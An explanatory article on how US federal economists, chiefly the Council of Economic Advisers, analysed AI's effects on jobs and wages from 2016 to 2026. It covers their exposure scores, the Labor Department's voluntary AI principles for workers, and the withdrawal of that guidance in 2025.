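# US government economists on AI and jobs, 2024 to 2026

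## Who are these economists, and how do they think about technology and jobs?

Economists in several parts of the US federal government study how artificial intelligence (AI) may change employment and pay. Their most detailed analyses come from the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), a small White House body. The CEA wrote about the subject in 2016 and 2019, and twice more in 2024, first in a chapter of the annual *Economic Report of the President* in March and then in a longer empirical report in July. The Labor Department, federal statisticians and Federal Reserve staff have added advice, survey data and research.

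Most of this work relies on the distinction between substitution and complementarity. Substitution, or automation, is when a technology does work that people used to do for pay. Complementarity, or augmentation, is when it makes workers more productive, so that employers want more of them or pay them more. The same machine often substitutes for some workers and complements others. Even in a year when total employment rises, a person can suffer displacement, the loss of a job because an employer no longer needs that work from them.

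### The federal bodies and their distance from the president

Congress created the CEA in 1946 to advise the president. Under the U.S. Code, the president appoints its three members, and the Senate must confirm the chair. Members must be exceptionally qualified to interpret economic developments, and their duties include helping to prepare the *Economic Report*, appraising federal programs and producing whatever studies the president requests. Stephen Miran, who chaired the CEA in 2025, kept the post when he joined the Federal Reserve's board that September, taking unpaid leave instead of resigning, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. In April 2026 President Trump nominated the University of Minnesota economist Christopher Phelan to succeed him, according to AP's *Trump picks a University of Minnesota professor to lead his economic council* (2026).

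The National Economic Council, also in the White House, has a different role from the similarly named CEA. President Clinton created it in 1993 through *Executive Order 12835* to coordinate economic policy and keep decisions consistent with the president's stated goals. He left analysis and forecasting to the CEA. A statement on AI and jobs from the National Economic Council's director is therefore best read as the administration's position.

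The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which produces the monthly employment figures, is part of the Labor Department, whose secretary serves the president. But the bureau operates without direction from the department, and most of its staff are career civil servants, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*. Trump dismissed McEntarfer in August 2025, after a weak jobs report, and accused her of rigging the numbers. A commissioner could hardly have done so. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) notes that commissioners have no part in producing the job estimates and see them only shortly before release.

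A year later Mutikani (2026), reporting for Reuters, could point to no evidence of manipulation, and the bureau had continued to publish bad news, including months of job losses. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a career BLS economist, as the new commissioner. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Brett Matsumoto, Commissioner* (2026) lists him as a former senior economist at the CEA, so these bodies do share people. The damage to the bureau's capacity is clearer. Mutikani cites an estimate that more than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026, and there is no unemployment rate for October 2025 because a government shutdown halted the household survey.

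The Federal Reserve, the central bank, is the furthest from White House control, though the president nominates its governors and has been testing the limits of his power over it. Trump tried to fire one governor, Lisa Cook, in August 2025, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the move. In 2026 the Senate confirmed his choice of chair, Kevin Warsh, according to WHYY's *Senate confirms Trump pick Warsh as chairman of the Federal Reserve* (2026). Those fights concern the bank's leadership. Its staff economists publish research under their own names, and their papers do not represent the board's views.

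### The reports of 2016 and 2019, and the order of 2023

In December 2016, a month before President Obama left office, the Executive Office of the President published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*. The report, by staff from the Council of Economic Advisers, the National Economic Council and three other White House offices, cited estimates that 9 to 47 percent of jobs were under threat over the next decade or two. Much of that gap comes from whether researchers assessed whole occupations or the tasks within them. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne asked AI experts which occupations machines could feasibly replace, and arrived at 47 percent. Researchers at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, looked at the separate tasks in each occupation and arrived at 9 percent, because few jobs consist only of tasks that can be automated.

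The CEA then sorted the Frey and Osborne results by wage. Of jobs paying under $20 an hour, 83 percent would come under pressure from automation, compared with 31 percent of those paying $20 to $40 and 4 percent of those paying more. The accompanying chart labels the same numbers as a median probability of automation, which is a different quantity, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages. For scale, the CEA noted that shrinking and closing businesses already destroy about 6 percent of US jobs every three months, and that new jobs usually more than replace them.

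The CEA also worked through one case in detail, estimating that self-driving vehicles might eliminate or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million of 3.7 million driving jobs. It gave lower weights to occupations with more duties besides driving: 80 to 100 percent for heavy-truck drivers, but only 30 to 40 percent for school-bus drivers, because someone would still have to look after the children. The estimate did not account for new jobs, and the CEA warned that the change might take years or decades.

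The Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) in Trump's first term was more confident. *Adapting to Technological Change with Artificial Intelligence while Mitigating Cyber Threats*, chapter 7 of the 2019 *Economic Report*, predicted that wages would move in three phases. They would first rise a little, as firms expanded in anticipation of the new machines. They would fall when the machines arrived and competed with people. In the long run, they would end up higher than before, because the high returns on AI would attract investment and new businesses.

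The optimism about the last phase rested on the principle of comparative advantage, which the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) illustrated with a shop. Machines arrange the displays 10 times better than people do, and handle the tills, suppliers and deliveries 20 times better. The owner still profits most by giving the displays to people and keeping the machines for the rest. The example correctly shows that people have a role even where machines are better at everything, but it doesn't show what their work would pay. If the machine is 10 times faster at displays, an hour of a person's arranging saves six minutes of machine time, so if machine time becomes very cheap, the person's hour does too. The CEA conceded in a footnote that if AI were a perfect substitute for people, labor's long-run gain in its model would be zero. It argued that market forces rule this case out because machines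 that differ from people are better investments than machines that resemble them. That is an empirical claim, and the chapter offered little evidence for it.

In October 2023, President Biden gave the CEA's chair 180 days to send him a new report on the labor-market effects of AI, under Section 6 of Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023). The labor secretary had the same deadline to report on how well federal agencies could support workers displaced by AI and to write a set of principles for employers. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, after the CEA had published both of its 2024 studies.

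### Skill, tasks and new work

The White House's March 2024 chapter, *An Economic Framework for Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, is based on three models that economists built to understand earlier technologies, especially the computer.

The oldest theory is skill-biased technological change, the idea that technology keeps raising employers' demand for highly educated workers relative to everyone else. The pay gap between college graduates and others (the college premium) widens when demand for graduates grows faster than their supply, and stops growing when supply catches up. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz called this a race between education and technology. The theory fits the late twentieth century well. The rising college premium alone accounts for 75 percent of the growth in US earnings inequality between 1980 and 2000, measured as the variance of the logarithm of hourly wages.

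After that, the model fits the data less well. The premium has been flat for about two decades, especially among men, while pay in the last decade rose comparatively fast for people who never finished high school. Ever-rising demand for graduates alone cannot explain this. Supply explains part of it, since the share of adults aged 25 and over with at least four years of college rose from 26 percent in 2000 to 38 percent in 2022. A deeper problem is that the model treats skill as a single quantity, usually years of schooling, and does not explain why machines should help more-skilled workers more than less-skilled ones.

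The CEA compares typists and stenographers with paralegals. These workers had similar schooling on average, so the model puts them in the same class and predicts much the same future for them. But after offices bought personal computers, employment of typists and stenographers dwindled, while paralegals gained in both numbers and pay. Roofers went on working much as they had for decades. Typists and paralegals fared differently because their jobs consisted of different tasks. Typists mostly turned speech or drafts into clean text, and word processors let lawyers do that themselves, which is an example of substitution. Paralegals also handle documents, but as a step in preparing a case. When that step takes less work, the rest of the job becomes worth more, which is an example of complementarity.

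David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed the task model in 2003. They sorted work by whether it is routine or nonroutine and whether it is manual or analytic. Computers take over routine tasks because a programmer can write out the steps. They have little effect on nonroutine manual work such as roofing, and they make nonroutine analytic work more productive. The older model lacked this explanation. In 2016, the Executive Office of the President cited the three economists' finding that the decline of routine manual tasks and the growth of nonroutine cognitive ones could explain about 60 percent of the shift in demand toward college-educated labor between 1970 and 1998.

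The model also predicts that automation should shrink the middle of the pay scale, where routine jobs tend to sit, while both ends grow. Economists do find this U-shaped pattern of job growth for 1980 to 2005. In two shorter periods the middle also shrank, but growth was concentrated at one end. In 2000 to 2005 most job growth came near the bottom, where real earnings were falling. In 2015 to 2019 nearly all of the growth in employment shares came in the best-paid fifth of occupations, and earnings rose broadly. Some researchers say the pattern began before the computer and link it to the move from manufacturing to services. If they are right, the model overstates technology's role.

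Generative AI also complicates the line between routine and nonroutine work. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (2026) points out that generative AI learns from examples and needs no written instructions. It can therefore take on nonroutine tasks that used to be safe from automation, such as writing prose or making a diagnosis, even though nobody knows how to spell out the steps.

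Neither model deals much with work that does not exist yet. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo put such work at the center of their new task framework. In it, technology automates some tasks but also creates others that people can initially do better than machines. Employment holds up as long as new tasks are created as fast as old ones are automated. The main evidence is that more than 60 percent of Americans working in 2018 held jobs that had not existed in 1940. Telephone operators, for example, have almost vanished, while wind turbine technicians are among the fastest-growing occupations.

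The White House economists called this framework especially promising for AI and named no weakness in it. They liked that it could explain why labor's share of national income fell in some periods of technological change and rose in others. But a framework that fits both outcomes cannot predict which one AI will bring unless someone measures the two rates, and nobody had done that for AI. The 60 percent figure also covers 78 years, which is longer than a laid-off operator can wait for new work. New work has tended to appear in cities and in occupations that require more education, and the Congressional Research Service adds that the people who lose the old jobs often do not get the new ones.

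### What past predictions can and cannot settle

People have feared technological unemployment for at least two centuries, and the CEA used that history to argue for caution. The usual example is John Maynard Keynes, who predicted in 1930 that within a century people would work no more than 15 hours a week. He was right that incomes would soar, but Americans aged 25 to 54 still average close to 40 hours, and the share of them in work is near its highest on record. Drawing on Autor, the CEA wrote that forecasters have "overwhelmingly incorrectly predicted substitution instead of complementarity."

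This is a good reason to distrust a confident forecast of mass unemployment, but it is weaker evidence about AI. Keynes's forecast was also partly right. He was wrong everywhere about how much working hours would change, but wrong about the direction mainly in the United States. The Executive Office of the President showed in 2016 that annual hours per worker fell substantially in most rich countries after 1950. The decline stopped only in the United States, in the late 1970s.

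The record also consists of totals, and total employment can be high even when particular people suffer lasting harm. American workers who lost jobs to plant closures and similar events still earned at least 10 percent less a decade or more later. Economists also struggle to isolate any one technology's effect on the totals. In a well-known paper that the CEA cites, John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke could not statistically distinguish the apparent wage effect of using a computer from that of using a pencil.

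The largest gap in the comparison with past technologies is that earlier machines left people something they did better. In 2016 the Executive Office of the President raised the possibility, in a passage it called speculative, that AI might not complement many people at all because it replicates intelligence itself. In 2024 the CEA acknowledged that AI's effects might differ from those of earlier automation because AI can perform additional tasks. AI may also change work faster, since much of the work it might affect is already done on computers, whereas factories took decades to rebuild around the electric motor.

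Whether a technology appears to complement workers or replace them can depend on the period studied, even for bank tellers, a favorite success story. Cash machines spread through US banks in the 1970s and 1980s, branches multiplied, and the number of tellers grew as their work moved from counting out cash to explaining financial services. An economist writing in 1995 would have concluded that the machines complemented tellers. Then banking went online, and teller employment fell.

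The CEA could not settle the question from past evidence, so it looked at what jobs consist of now. It used O*NET, a Labor Department database that includes ratings of each occupation on 41 general work activities. The ratings cover how important each activity is to the job and, on a seven-point scale, how demanding a level of it the job requires. Under "evaluating information to determine compliance," checking a form for completeness rates a 1, judging a complicated insurance claim a 4, and ruling on a complicated motion in court a 6. The CEA based its 2024 measure of AI exposure on these data, even though they describe jobs as people already do them and so can't include tasks that AI has yet to create or show whether an employer has adopted AI.

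## How did the White House estimate in 2024 which workers AI might displace?

Economists at the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) introduced their measure in the White House's March 2024 chapter. Their July paper, *Potential Labor Market Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, contains the formulas, further results and several comparisons with past data. They scored each occupation's AI exposure, which is higher when the activities that AI might perform or assist with are more central to the job. They also scored its performance requirements, meaning how difficult those activities are in that job. In July they labeled occupations with high exposure and low requirements "potentially AI-vulnerable." About one worker in ten had such a job.

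### From job ratings to two scores

The CEA marked 16 of the 41 activities in O*NET as exposed to AI. It took the list from *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?*, a 2023 analysis by the Pew Research Center, a polling and research organization. Pew's analysts used their own judgment to rate 16 activities as high exposure, 16 as medium and nine as low. The high group includes processing information, working with computers and thinking creatively, but also operating vehicles and dealing directly with the public. The CEA merged the medium and low groups, so giving advice and interpreting information for others count as no more exposed in its measure than handling and moving objects.

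O*NET's importance ratings run from 1 to 5. Some activities get higher ratings than others across the whole economy, so the CEA standardized the ratings to make them comparable. For each activity, it took an occupation's rating, subtracted the average for the workforce and divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings spread around their average. Suppose that working with computers has an average rating of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. An occupation with a rating of 3.5 then gets +1 for that activity. The CEA did the same with O*NET's separate ratings of difficulty, and calculated the two scores as follows:

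Exposure = average standardized importance of the 16 exposed activities − average standardized importance of the other 25

Performance requirements = average standardized difficulty of the 16 exposed activities

The CEA then drew two lines. It called an occupation highly exposed if its exposure score was in the top quarter of all occupations, which meant a score of at least about 0.25. Every occupation counted equally in setting that line, however many people worked in it, so the top quarter of occupations turned out to hold 20 percent of workers. For performance requirements the CEA used the median, the point with half of all hours worked on either side, which is close to zero. Three invented jobs show how the scores work:

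| Invented job | Importance of the 16 | Importance of the other 25 | Exposure | Difficulty of the 16 | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Records clerk | +0.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.7 | Exposed, potentially vulnerable |
| Analyst | +0.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 | +0.8 | Exposed, high requirements |
| Department head | +0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 | +0.8 | Not highly exposed |

The clerk's exposure is 0.5 − (−0.1), or 0.6. The department head does just as much AI-exposed work, but managing people matters even more to that job, so the exposure score is negative. Something similar may explain why human resources managers are the least exposed occupation in the real data, at −0.67, even though the exposed activities in their jobs are more difficult than those in most jobs. A low score means only that other activities matter more to the job, so AI may still be useful there.

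Among the major occupational groups, architecture and engineering is the most exposed. Its score of 0.44 means that the 16 activities are, on average, nearly half a standard deviation more important to these jobs than the other 25. Its performance requirements score of 0.81 means that these workers do the exposed activities at a difficulty about 0.8 standard deviations above the workforce average. As a result, 90 percent of them are in highly exposed occupations but only 4 percent are in potentially vulnerable ones. Vulnerable workers are most common in transportation and in office and administrative support. They make up nearly half of office and administrative support workers, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2024).

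Exposure to AI alone doesn't determine whether AI will replace workers or help them. The CEA used the difficulty of the work to distinguish the two, assuming that harder work costs more to automate. If full automation is too expensive, an employer is more likely to give the worker an AI tool.

Evidence from the computer era offers some support for this. The CEA compared its scores with measures of task content that Autor had built with another economist, David Dorn. Performance requirements had a correlation of 0.61 with abstract work, such as solving problems and coordinating people, which computers seem to have complemented. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.) AI exposure correlated less strongly, at 0.29, with the routine work that computers often took over. The CEA was in effect predicting that AI would continue the pattern set by computers. That is less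 certain for generative AI, which can do some abstract work itself.

### Which workers have these jobs

The CEA applied its scores to people who worked full-time all year, using the Census Bureau's 2022 American Community Survey. Its 20 percent in highly exposed occupations was close to the 19 percent that the Pew Research Center had found. Half of the exposed workers, or 10 percent of the total, also had low performance requirements. The White House's March chapter breaks both figures down:

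| Workers | Highly exposed | Exposed with low requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 20% | 10% |
| Men | 19% | 9% |
| Women | 20% | 12% |
| White | 20% | 10% |
| Black | 19% | 12% |
| Hispanic | 17% | 11% |
| Asian | 23% | 7% |
| Did not finish high school | 11% | 9% |
| High school graduate | 17% | 14% |
| Some college | 22% | 14% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 21% | 6% |

The most exposed groups are often not the most vulnerable. Of the four racial and ethnic groups shown, Asian workers have the highest exposure and the lowest vulnerability. College graduates are more exposed than people who stopped at high school, but less than half as likely to work in a vulnerable occupation. Men and women differ by only one percentage point in exposure and three in vulnerability.

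Exposure to AI peaks in the lower middle of the pay scale and again near the top. The CEA ranked occupations by average earnings and divided them into ten groups. More than a third of workers in the third and fourth groups from the bottom were in highly exposed occupations, as were more than a quarter of those in the top two groups. Exposed workers near the top include electrical engineers and airline pilots, whose jobs have high performance requirements, while those in the lower middle include bookkeeping clerks, proofreaders and municipal clerks, whose jobs have low requirements.

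If AI replaces clerks and makes engineers more productive, income inequality will grow. The CEA called this outcome "by no means guaranteed," partly because an employer saves more by automating a highly paid job. It also cited a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas survey of business executives, in which most firms adopting AI expected no change in their need for workers. Among those that did expect a change, more planned to cut low- and middle-skilled jobs than to add them, while the reverse was true for high-skilled jobs.

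The July report added analysis by age and place. Workers under 25 have the lowest exposure, and exposure is fairly level across older ages, but vulnerability keeps rising with age. The CEA suggested that this is partly because younger workers are more likely to have finished college. Older workers also have fewer years to recover the cost of retraining, and recent European studies have found that losing a job harms them more.

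The exposed share varies little between large regions of the country, from 18.5 percent in the East South Central states, such as Kentucky and Alabama, to 20.5 percent on the Pacific coast. Local differences are bigger. Exposure is highest in the densest urban areas, while vulnerable jobs are more common in rural ones. The CEA listed the 25 local areas with the most exposed employment and the 25 with the most vulnerable employment, and only southern Manatee County, Florida, appeared on both lists. But the link with population density is weak, and the CEA thought density alone would be only modestly useful for finding affected workers.

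### Why 10 percent is not a forecast of job losses

Axios soon reported the 10 percent figure in *10% of workers are vulnerable to AI, advisers tell Biden*, along with the CEA's warning that these workers would not all lose their jobs. But Axios also wrote that 20 percent of workers were highly exposed and that "10% of them" had low requirements, which sounds like a tenth of the exposed group, when the correct share is about half.

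The 10 percent figure depends mostly on where the CEA set its two cutoffs. A looser definition of high exposure would have produced a larger figure, even with no change in what AI can do. The formula also doesn't account for how well AI performs the 16 activities or what it costs, so the result would have been the same whether or not AI improved after the CEA published the chapter.

The measure is meant to identify people whose tasks are likely to change, and a job can still exist after its tasks change greatly. The White House economists reused the 2016 report's example of the school bus driver, who might still have to look after the children on a self-driving bus. They added that airliners still have pilots, although autopilots have done part of the flying for more than a century.

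In July the CEA added that its method does not predict total employment or when jobs might be affected. The method cannot predict total employment because it cannot account for tasks that do not exist yet. On timing, the CEA noted that several researchers expected sizable productivity gains from AI to begin within the decade. The CEA thought effects on jobs could follow a similar schedule, but it did not derive this from its scores.

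### Looking for early signs in past data

The CEA first compared industries. Its economists took each industry's payroll employment growth in 2023, subtracted its average annual growth from 2007 to 2019, and checked whether the difference was related to the share of the industry's workers in exposed occupations. They looked separately at exposed occupations with high and low requirements. If AI were already replacing the vulnerable workers and helping the others, the two groups should have shown different patterns, but in the White House's March chapter the patterns were similar. Industries with many exposed workers had grown slightly less relative to trend, but exposure explained very little. The economists concluded that AI was neither complementing nor replacing workers on a large scale.

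In the July version, the CEA found a slightly negative relationship for workers with low requirements, and again said that substantial substitution would probably have produced a stronger one. But this was a weak test. Legal services was the most exposed industry on the July list, yet only 41 percent of its workers were in highly exposed occupations. Losses in a few occupations could easily go unnoticed in an industry's total. Totals can also miss people who lose a job while others are being hired, and *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (2023) warns that employment data may be uncorrelated with job losses. 2023 was also only the first full year after the release of ChatGPT, and many firms had yet to reorganize their work around AI.

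Occupations showed a clearer difference. Employment in the potentially vulnerable ones had grown more slowly than in the other two groups for nearly two decades, and the gap with high-requirement occupations widened in the late 2010s. The CEA counted this as evidence for its "potentially vulnerable" label. The slow growth does show that demand for these workers was already weak, but it began long before generative AI, so generative AI cannot have started it. Computers and the internet are more likely causes, and the CEA acknowledged that it could not separate their effects from AI's. Employment in the three groups grew at similar rates again between 2021 and 2022, the latest years in this comparison, but the recovery from the pandemic makes that hard to interpret.

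The CEA also followed individual workers through the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate, which interviews some of the same people a year apart. It calculated how often workers stayed in their occupation, moved to another or stopped working between 2022 and 2023, and compared these rates with those for 2015 to 2019. Workers from every group had become more likely to move into exposed jobs with high requirements and less likely to move into those with low requirements. People already in low-requirement jobs had become more likely to change occupation, usually to one with little AI exposure.

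These movements fit the theory, but all the changes were small. People often describe their occupations inaccurately in surveys, and retraining for a new career can take longer than a year. Workers in 2023 were also less likely than before the pandemic to leave employment. A strong job market, in which people can move up more easily, might produce much the same pattern without AI.

The CEA also used older editions of O*NET to see how jobs had changed since 2007. By 2022 the average worker's AI-exposed activities had become nearly 0.3 standard deviations more difficult. Other activities had become harder by a similar amount, so the CEA concluded that AI was probably not the reason. About 80 percent of the increase came from changes within occupations, and the rest came from people moving into harder ones. But in the potentially vulnerable occupations, the median worker's requirements had barely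 risen. The CEA suggested that these workers might be at greater risk because their jobs had not adapted.

The way the CEA formed its groups weakens this last finding. It classified occupations by their recent scores and then looked at how those scores had changed since 2007. An occupation that had become much more demanding over that period was more likely to end up above the median and so count as having high requirements. The groups' histories would therefore differ somewhat even if those histories had no bearing on how AI will affect the occupations.

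### How much depends on the assumptions

Exposure scores rise smoothly from one occupation to the next, with no natural gap at which to divide them, and the same is true of performance requirements. Eligibility interviewers for government programs have the highest exposure of any occupation, but they are not classed as vulnerable because their performance requirements are at the 53rd percentile. Commercial and industrial designers are less exposed, but they are classed as vulnerable because their requirements are at the 49th percentile.

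To address this concern, the CEA tried counting the top half of occupations as exposed, and then only the top tenth. Each time, exposure was still highest in the lower middle of the pay scale and rose again toward the top. Vulnerability also stayed concentrated in the lower middle when the CEA varied its definition of vulnerability. This is good evidence that the pattern does not depend on one cutoff, but it does not make the 10 percent total any less arbitrary.

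The CEA also compared its exposure measure with those of other researchers, and all were positively correlated with it. Pew's had the highest correlation, at 0.95. But Pew and the CEA used the same 16 activities and the same database, so the high correlation mainly shows that standardizing the ratings made little difference. It is not evidence that Pew's analysts chose the right activities. None of the other measures included performance requirements, so the CEA conceded that the comparison gave only limited support to its predictions about which workers AI would replace and which it would help.

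Other measures of exposure can give quite different rankings. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) averages several of them and finds sales among the most exposed fields, whereas the CEA's 25 least exposed occupations include cashiers, door-to-door sellers and retail supervisors. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, show that changing only the weight an index gives to uses of AI that need further software can change whether it counts more or fewer exposed workers than the leading 2023 measure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since combined five outside sources, two of which draw on how people actually use AI.

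The estimate's weakest assumption is that work that is hard for people is also expensive to automate. The White House economists acknowledged that robots struggle with many tasks involving flexible materials, which people handle without much trouble. Conversely, software can quickly do some tasks that take people years of training.

Some of the scores are also hard to believe. Judicial law clerks, who help judges research and draft opinions, are at only the 20th percentile for performance requirements, so the CEA's method labels them potentially vulnerable. Writers and authors are at the 7th percentile and are also among the 25 least exposed occupations. These requirement scores are probably low because the formula gives all 16 activities equal weight, including operating vehicles and controlling machines. Someone who does one or two of the activities at a very high level and hardly does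 the rest can have a low average.

The July report also cites a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond in which call center workers received an AI assistant, and the least experienced and least skilled gained the most in productivity. That study compared workers within one occupation, while the CEA's measure compares occupations, so the two do not directly conflict. An employer whose staff become more productive might also hire fewer of them. But the result undermines the idea that AI mainly complements people who already do difficult work. The CEA acknowledged this, writing that "current performance requirements may not be predictive of future help or harm."

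## What did the government advise for workers, and what became of the advice?

In the last part of the March 2024 chapter, the White House economists turned from measuring AI's effects to advising on how to respond to them. They saw only limited evidence that AI would put people out of work permanently. But they thought many people could lose their current jobs during the transition, and most of their advice on labor was about helping those people through it.

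### Help for people who lose their jobs

The White House economists warned that workers can suffer lasting losses like those that followed plant closures even when employers are hiring, and that a weak economy makes these losses considerably worse. The chapter cites a study of Dutch employers in which workers displaced by automation were less likely than their peers to be working and more likely to have retired.

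The other precedent was import competition, which hit particular industries and places. The harm lasted for years and spread to the wider local economy. Even a city with plenty of employers can be a bad place to look for work if many other people have just been laid off there. The CEA therefore thought aid to particular places could be useful.

These precedents mostly involve layoffs. If employers respond to AI by leaving vacancies unfilled, some of the people harmed will be those who were never hired, and programs for displaced workers won't reach them.

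The CEA started with unemployment insurance, which gives people time to look for a suitable job and keeps some of them from giving up on work. It also favored adding training and help in finding work. Its most specific suggestion was to revive and expand Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Research cited in the chapter found that the program raised workers' total earnings by tens of thousands of dollars over the following years. However, the skills they gained appeared to lose value over time, which is a bigger worry when technology is changing quickly. The proposal also faced a political obstacle, since the program had begun shutting down in July 2022 because Congress declined to renew it.

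A version for AI would have to establish who qualifies. A company might buy AI as a service, build its own or use a product that contains it, so even the employer may not know how far AI contributed to a layoff. The CEA conceded that the government can't easily help people displaced by AI if it can't identify them. Unemployment insurance largely avoids this problem, because laid-off workers don't have to show that AI caused the layoff.

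On training, the CEA distinguished skills that are useful anywhere from skills that are useful at only one firm. Employers have good reason to teach firm-specific skills, since workers can't take them to a competitor and so have little power to demand higher pay. Portable skills protect workers better, but an employer who pays to teach them may lose the worker. The CEA expected much AI training to teach less portable skills because many companies use customized AI systems. It recommended registered apprenticeships, in which people earn a wage while learning to a common standard that other employers recognize.

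### Regulation, taxes and promises

The chapter's advice on regulation was more general. The White House economists concluded that AI markets are especially likely to fail without suitable laws, because contracts cannot cover everything a system might do and sellers usually know much more than buyers about how it works. They saw advantages in deciding who is liable before an accident happens, and cited the principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. They also warned about agreements that tie workers to one employer, such as noncompete clauses, because people with AI skills need to be able to change jobs.

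The government economists were cautious about a special tax on AI, which some technology executives had proposed to pay for retraining, because taxing investment can reduce future growth. Some economists argue that low taxes on capital already encourage too much automation. They would rather correct the general tax rates, and see a use for an AI tax only if that is impossible. In other models, an extra tax on AI helps in the short run but not in the long run.

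The economists also doubted that voluntary promises would last. Fifteen leading AI companies had made commitments to the White House on matters such as cybersecurity and discrimination. The economists reasoned that a company will take a profitable action without promising to. If the action is costly, the company has a reason not to promise, and if it promises anyway, it may lose business to rivals that don't. They thought these commitments had a relatively good chance of lasting because it is hard for new competitors to enter the generative AI market.

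### The Labor Department's principles

Two months later, on May 16, 2024, the Labor Department published a voluntary code of its own, with eight principles for developers and employers. It added detailed best practices on October 16 (the date given in K&L Gates' *The DOL Publishes Best Practices That Employers Can Follow*). The department's *Artificial Intelligence and Worker Well-being* combines the principles and best practices. The table gives the main requests under each principle.

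| Principle | Mainly for | What it asks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centering worker empowerment | Both | Give workers and their representatives real input, from design through to oversight. Bargain in good faith over AI where there is a union. |
| Ethically developing AI | Developers | Assess how products affect workers, get independent audits and publish the results. Make sure that people who prepare training data have decent jobs. |
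| Governance and human oversight | Employers | Do not rely on AI alone for decisions such as hiring, pay and dismissal. Explain its role and let workers appeal to a person. |
| Transparency | Employers | Give advance notice of AI that affects workers. Let them see and correct the data behind important decisions, where feasible. |
| Protecting labor and employment rights | Both | Keep AI from undermining organizing, safety, pay and protection from discrimination. Check for discriminatory effects before using it. |
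| Using AI to enable workers | Employers | Choose systems that assist workers and improve their jobs. Try them out first and keep monitoring to a minimum. |
| Supporting workers affected by AI | Employers | Train people before their jobs disappear. Where feasible, move displaced workers to other jobs in the organization. |
| Responsible use of worker data | Both | Collect only what a legitimate business purpose requires, protect it, and get consent before sharing it outside the business, unless the law requires disclosure. |

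The department called the first principle its "North Star" and meant it to guide the rest. The sixth comes closest to the economists' distinction between complementarity and substitution, since in it the department asks employers to choose complementarity. The language on pay, however, is weak. Acting Secretary Julie Su wrote in the introduction that workers should share in the rewards of AI, but under the best practices an employer whose profits rise merely "can consider" how to share them.

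The Labor Department's principles cover worse working conditions, a harm that the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) left out of its estimates. In a footnote to its July report, the CEA pointed out that worse conditions can hurt people whether AI complements their work or replaces it. Its measure of vulnerable occupations therefore does not predict this harm. Nurses, for example, might keep their jobs and get more done with AI, yet be worse off because software keeps changing their shifts. The CEA referred employers to the principles for harms like this.

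None of the principles is binding, but several restate existing legal duties. A store might use software that predicts customer numbers and rewrites the staff schedule every afternoon. The Department of Labor advised that such software should not leave workers with less notice of changes or too little rest between shifts, but cited no law that requires this. The employer's legal duties are the same whether a manager or a program draws up the schedule. If the software cuts pay or breaks that workers are legally due, the employer may be violating the Fair Labor Standards Act, the main federal law on wages and hours. If managers use it to find out who is organizing a union, the National Labor Relations Act applies.

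### Could voluntary advice work?

Nobody could enforce the voluntary parts of the advice. The CEA's doubts about the AI companies' promises apply even more strongly to employers, because it is much easier to open a restaurant or a warehouse than to build a leading AI model. An employer that gives generous notice of shifts can always face a new competitor that does not.

Lawyers who advise employers still told them to pay attention. Kelley, Wang and O'Brien, in *DOL Issues Artificial Intelligence Principles*, took the nonbinding May document as a sign of growing federal interest in AI at work. National Law Review's *An Oxymoron or a Road Map?* points out that the principles closely resembled recent guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Labor Department's office for federal contractors. Both agencies enforced rules against discrimination, so an employer that ignored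 the principles might also have been ignoring the agencies' views of the law. This gave employers a reason to comply only as long as the agencies held those views.

Cost is another concern, especially for small businesses, because independent audits, published evaluations and appeals all take money and staff time. The Department of Labor responded by making everything optional, so an employer could commit to the principles without adopting any of the best practices. That removes the burden, but it also makes a commitment weak evidence of how a company treats its workers.

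The department also argued that consulting workers benefits both them and their employers, and the White House economists cited research suggesting that it could help AI projects succeed. If so, the advice might have changed the behavior of employers who didn't know this. Where workers' and employers' interests conflict, a union contract is stronger than advice because the union can enforce it. Screenwriters and actors won protections against some uses of AI in their 2023 contracts, but most American workers have no union to negotiate for them.

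### What happened after January 2025

The full guidance had been public for about three months when President Trump, on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, revoked Executive Order 14110, under which the department had written it. *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach* (Cullen, 2025) reports that the Labor Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission removed AI guidance from their websites that month, after Trump ordered a review of Biden-era AI policies. Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) lists the October best practices among the documents the Labor Department took down.

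The Department of Labor's 2024 news release on the principles, *Biden-Harris administration announces groundbreaking AI principles for worker well-being*, is still online but now has a notice that it may not reflect current policy. The department's main AI page, *Artificial Intelligence*, contains only a compliance plan, the department's AI strategies and an inventory of AI uses.

The principles were never legally binding, so removing them did not change employers' legal duties. Employers may have lost more practical help with the removal of an April 2024 bulletin, which Cooley also lists. It explained how using AI could break existing laws on pay, family leave, breaks for nursing mothers and lie detector tests. Those laws still apply, but enforcing worker protections requires staff. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, Senator Patty Murray said the department had fired most of the staff who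 protect federal contractors' workers from discrimination (Freking, 2026, *Trump's Labor nominee touts experience and fraud prevention as he seeks confirmation*). The 2024 best practices had referred contractors to a guide to AI from the office where those staff worked.

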